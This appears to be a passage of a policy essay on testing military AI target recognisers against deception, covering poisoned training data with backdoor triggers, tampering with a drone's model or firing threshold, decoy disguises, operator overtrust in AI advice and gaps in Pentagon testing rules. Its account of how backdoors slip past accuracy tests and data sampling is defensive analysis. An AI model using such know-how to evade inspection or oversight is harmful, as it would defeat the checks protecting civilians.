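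Ordinary accuracy tests will miss a good backdoor because their images do not contain the mark that triggers it. Inspecting a sample of the training data may also miss it. If 100 of 10,000 images are poisoned, an inspector who checks 200 at random has an 87 per cent chance of drawing at least one. With only 10 poisoned images, the chance falls to 18 per cent. The inspector must also recognise the poisoned image as suspicious.

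Records of where images came from reduce the number that need inspection. A programme can log who supplied and labelled each image and store a digital fingerprint that reveals later changes. The testing manual requires programmes to document the training data's "pedigree" and history, one of its strongest requirements on this subject. Testers could also retrain the recogniser on images they trust and look for cases where the two versions disagree. The manual calls this kind of comparison differential testing. It exposes a backdoor only if some of the test images carry the mark.

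Smith and colleagues point out that an intruder may have easier options than poisoning, such as replacing the saved model or editing a settings file. Lowering the drone's firing threshold from 0.80 to 0.40 would endanger more buses than a few mislabelled pictures. The record of origin should therefore also cover the model and settings on the fielded drone, with a check that they match the ones the testers used.

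### Whether the operator would notice

Many safety arguments depend on a person rejecting the machine's bad calls. A bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would make it Pentagon policy to use AI and autonomy as widely as practicable while providing "continuous and rigorous human oversight". The protection this oversight gives depends on how often people notice a mistake.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues measured how people respond to unreliable AI advice in simulated decisions to kill in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Volunteers saw a rapid series of images marked as showing enemies or civilians. They then had to recall how one of the images had been marked and decide whether to fire. A robot gave random advice, and the volunteers could change their answer. When the advice contradicted their answer, they reversed it in most cases. Their accuracy fell from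 about 70 per cent before the advice to about 50 per cent after it, no better than chance.

The volunteers were not trained operators, and the task made them unsure of their memories, which probably increased the robot's influence. An operator watching live video of a bus has more evidence to judge from than they had.

Michael Horowitz, who led the directive's 2023 revision, and Lauren Kahn ran a larger aircraft-identification experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), they report that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, a tendency that levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short familiarisation course might therefore make operators worse at catching deceptions, which is a good reason to test them after training.

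Such a test would mix spoofed targets with real ones. Suppose an operator reviews 200 vehicles that the recogniser has labelled "tank", and 20 of them are disguised buses or lorries. An operator who approves everything will be right 90 per cent of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor measure. Testers need to measure the share of the 20 disguised vehicles that the operator rejects and the share of the 180 real tanks that the operator wrongly rejects.

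They also need separate figures for each kind of disguise. Suppose painted roofs fool the recogniser on 60 of 100 buses and operators approve 10 per cent of those shots, so the drone attacks 6 buses. If fake launch tubes fool the recogniser on 60 of 100 lorries but operators approve 90 per cent of those shots, the drone attacks 54 lorries. An average over both disguises would hide how rarely operators stop the mistaken attacks on lorries.

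The Department of Defense's testing manual requires an evaluation of users' ability to recognise and react to "unexpected" behaviour by the system. A fooled recogniser may behave as usual, drawing a box round a vehicle and giving it a high score. Testers could satisfy the clause by evaluating how users respond to obvious faults, such as frozen screens and erratic flight. The directive requires the services' training to help operators understand how enemy actions can limit a system, but it does not require anyone to measure whether the training worked.

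### After the enemy changes its decoys

A deception test goes out of date when the enemy adopts a new deception, and the programme may first learn of it in the field. The National Academies observe that safety considerations "are not always apparent until a system operates in the real world". Useful evidence would be a dated test result for each known deception and how long the programme needs to test a new one.

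If it takes 5 days to report a new decoy, 10 to build a copy and 15 to fly the trials, the weapon operates for a month on test results that may no longer apply. A commander who knows this can require an operator's approval for every shot during that month. A programme could measure the delay in an exercise by having the red team introduce an unannounced decoy.

A draft scheme might shorten the reporting stage. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, from the law firm Wiley, describes how Pentagon and contractor staff could use it to report AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The draft defines a vulnerability to include any exploitable weakness that could create safety risks, which is broad enough to cover a pattern that fools a drone. A unit that discovered such a pattern could report it, which could protect every other unit with the same software.

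### Tests that outsiders cannot see

A Pentagon tester could plausibly object that all this evidence already exists in classified files. An army would be foolish to publish which patterns fool its drones, and the testing manual applies to secret programmes as well as open ones. Other tests may also help. Jamison (2026), in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*, reports a new manual on cyber testing during development. If a cyber test showed that an intruder could copy the model, the red team would know which threat model to use.

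The table, however, records what the documents require, and secret results do not change those requirements. A programme may comply whether it has an excellent classified red team or none, and the documents do not oblige it to keep a red team when money runs short.

Public evidence also suggests, though not decisively, that testing in practice does not adequately cover the vulnerabilities of machine-learning models. Smith and colleagues, who work at a laboratory with access to secret programmes, wrote in 2023 that evaluating these vulnerabilities was a gap in current testing practice. DARPA considered the operational risks largely unknown when it launched SABER. Practice may have improved since, particularly after the testing manual took effect in December 2024.

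Cleared auditors could settle the matter without revealing any patterns. They could count how many of the AI-enabled weapons fielded since then have a written threat model, how many were tested with a physical attack by people who had the trained model, and how many have a result for each kind of disguise. Congress could publish the three totals.

### A pass mark against an inventive enemy

Engineers object for a different reason, which is that no robustness threshold can be justified. A red team that succeeds on 2 per cent of passes sets only a lower limit on what an enemy could achieve, and a more skilled enemy might succeed on 60 per cent. Any threshold would then be arbitrary. It might also do harm, because a programme that must keep the red team's success rate below 5 per cent has a reason to hire a weak one.

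Much of this is right. Testers can sample ordinary buses at random, but not the ideas an enemy will have next year.

Most of the missing evidence is useful even if nobody has set a pass mark. This includes a threat model, a record of the training data and the measured rate at which a known decoy fools the system. Officials routinely accept risks under uncertainty. If a competent team fooled one drone in two days but could not fool another in a month, an official would have a sound reason to prefer the second, although neither figure predicts how often the drone would be fooled in war.

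Comparison can also justify some thresholds. If crews with binoculars fire at 4 per cent of the disguised lorries in a trial, a commander can reasonably require that the drone do no worse on the same lorries. The requirement could specify the red team's access and working time as well as the result, to discourage the use of weak red teams.

The Department of Defense's directive has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee research priorities that include establishing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. The directive gives no values and does not mention deception in that clause, but the clause implies that thresholds are possible, which is hard to reconcile with the view that any number must be arbitrary.

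### Reading the two regimes together

The best defence of the existing rules is that, read together, they already cover spoofing. MIL-STD-882E requires a programme to include every applicable requirement in its specification (4.3.1.b), so the specification must include the directive's clause on adversarial attacks and spoofing (2.9.b(4)). Tests under the directive must then check the AI against that specification (3.a(2)). On this reading, a programme breaks the rules if it leaves spoofing out of its specification or never tests the AI against it.

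The argument is persuasive within limits. Change 1 may have strengthened it, since Hales notes that the 2023 edits also put the standard's general requirements into contractually binding language. A senior reviewer who received a file with no deception test would have good grounds to send it back, although exempt weapons never go through senior review.

Together, the clauses mandate some requirement about spoofing and some test of it. If the specification names only one published pattern, a few error-free passes over it satisfy every clause, much as a weak evasion test satisfies the manual. No clause requires attacks by a team that has the trained model, so a reviewer who wanted them would have no clause to cite. The combined clauses also require nothing on calibration or shared failure, because neither document contains a duty on these subjects that the other could complete.

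Devoid and Middendorf, in *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*, disagree with the defenders. They accept that established safety processes handle general risk well, but argue that machine-learning components need their own specialised process. A separate process may be unnecessary for spoofing, since a few added sentences on threat models and red teams would give the existing chain specific content. Their case is stronger for poisoned training data and fleets that share one model, where MIL-STD-882E has no clause to extend.
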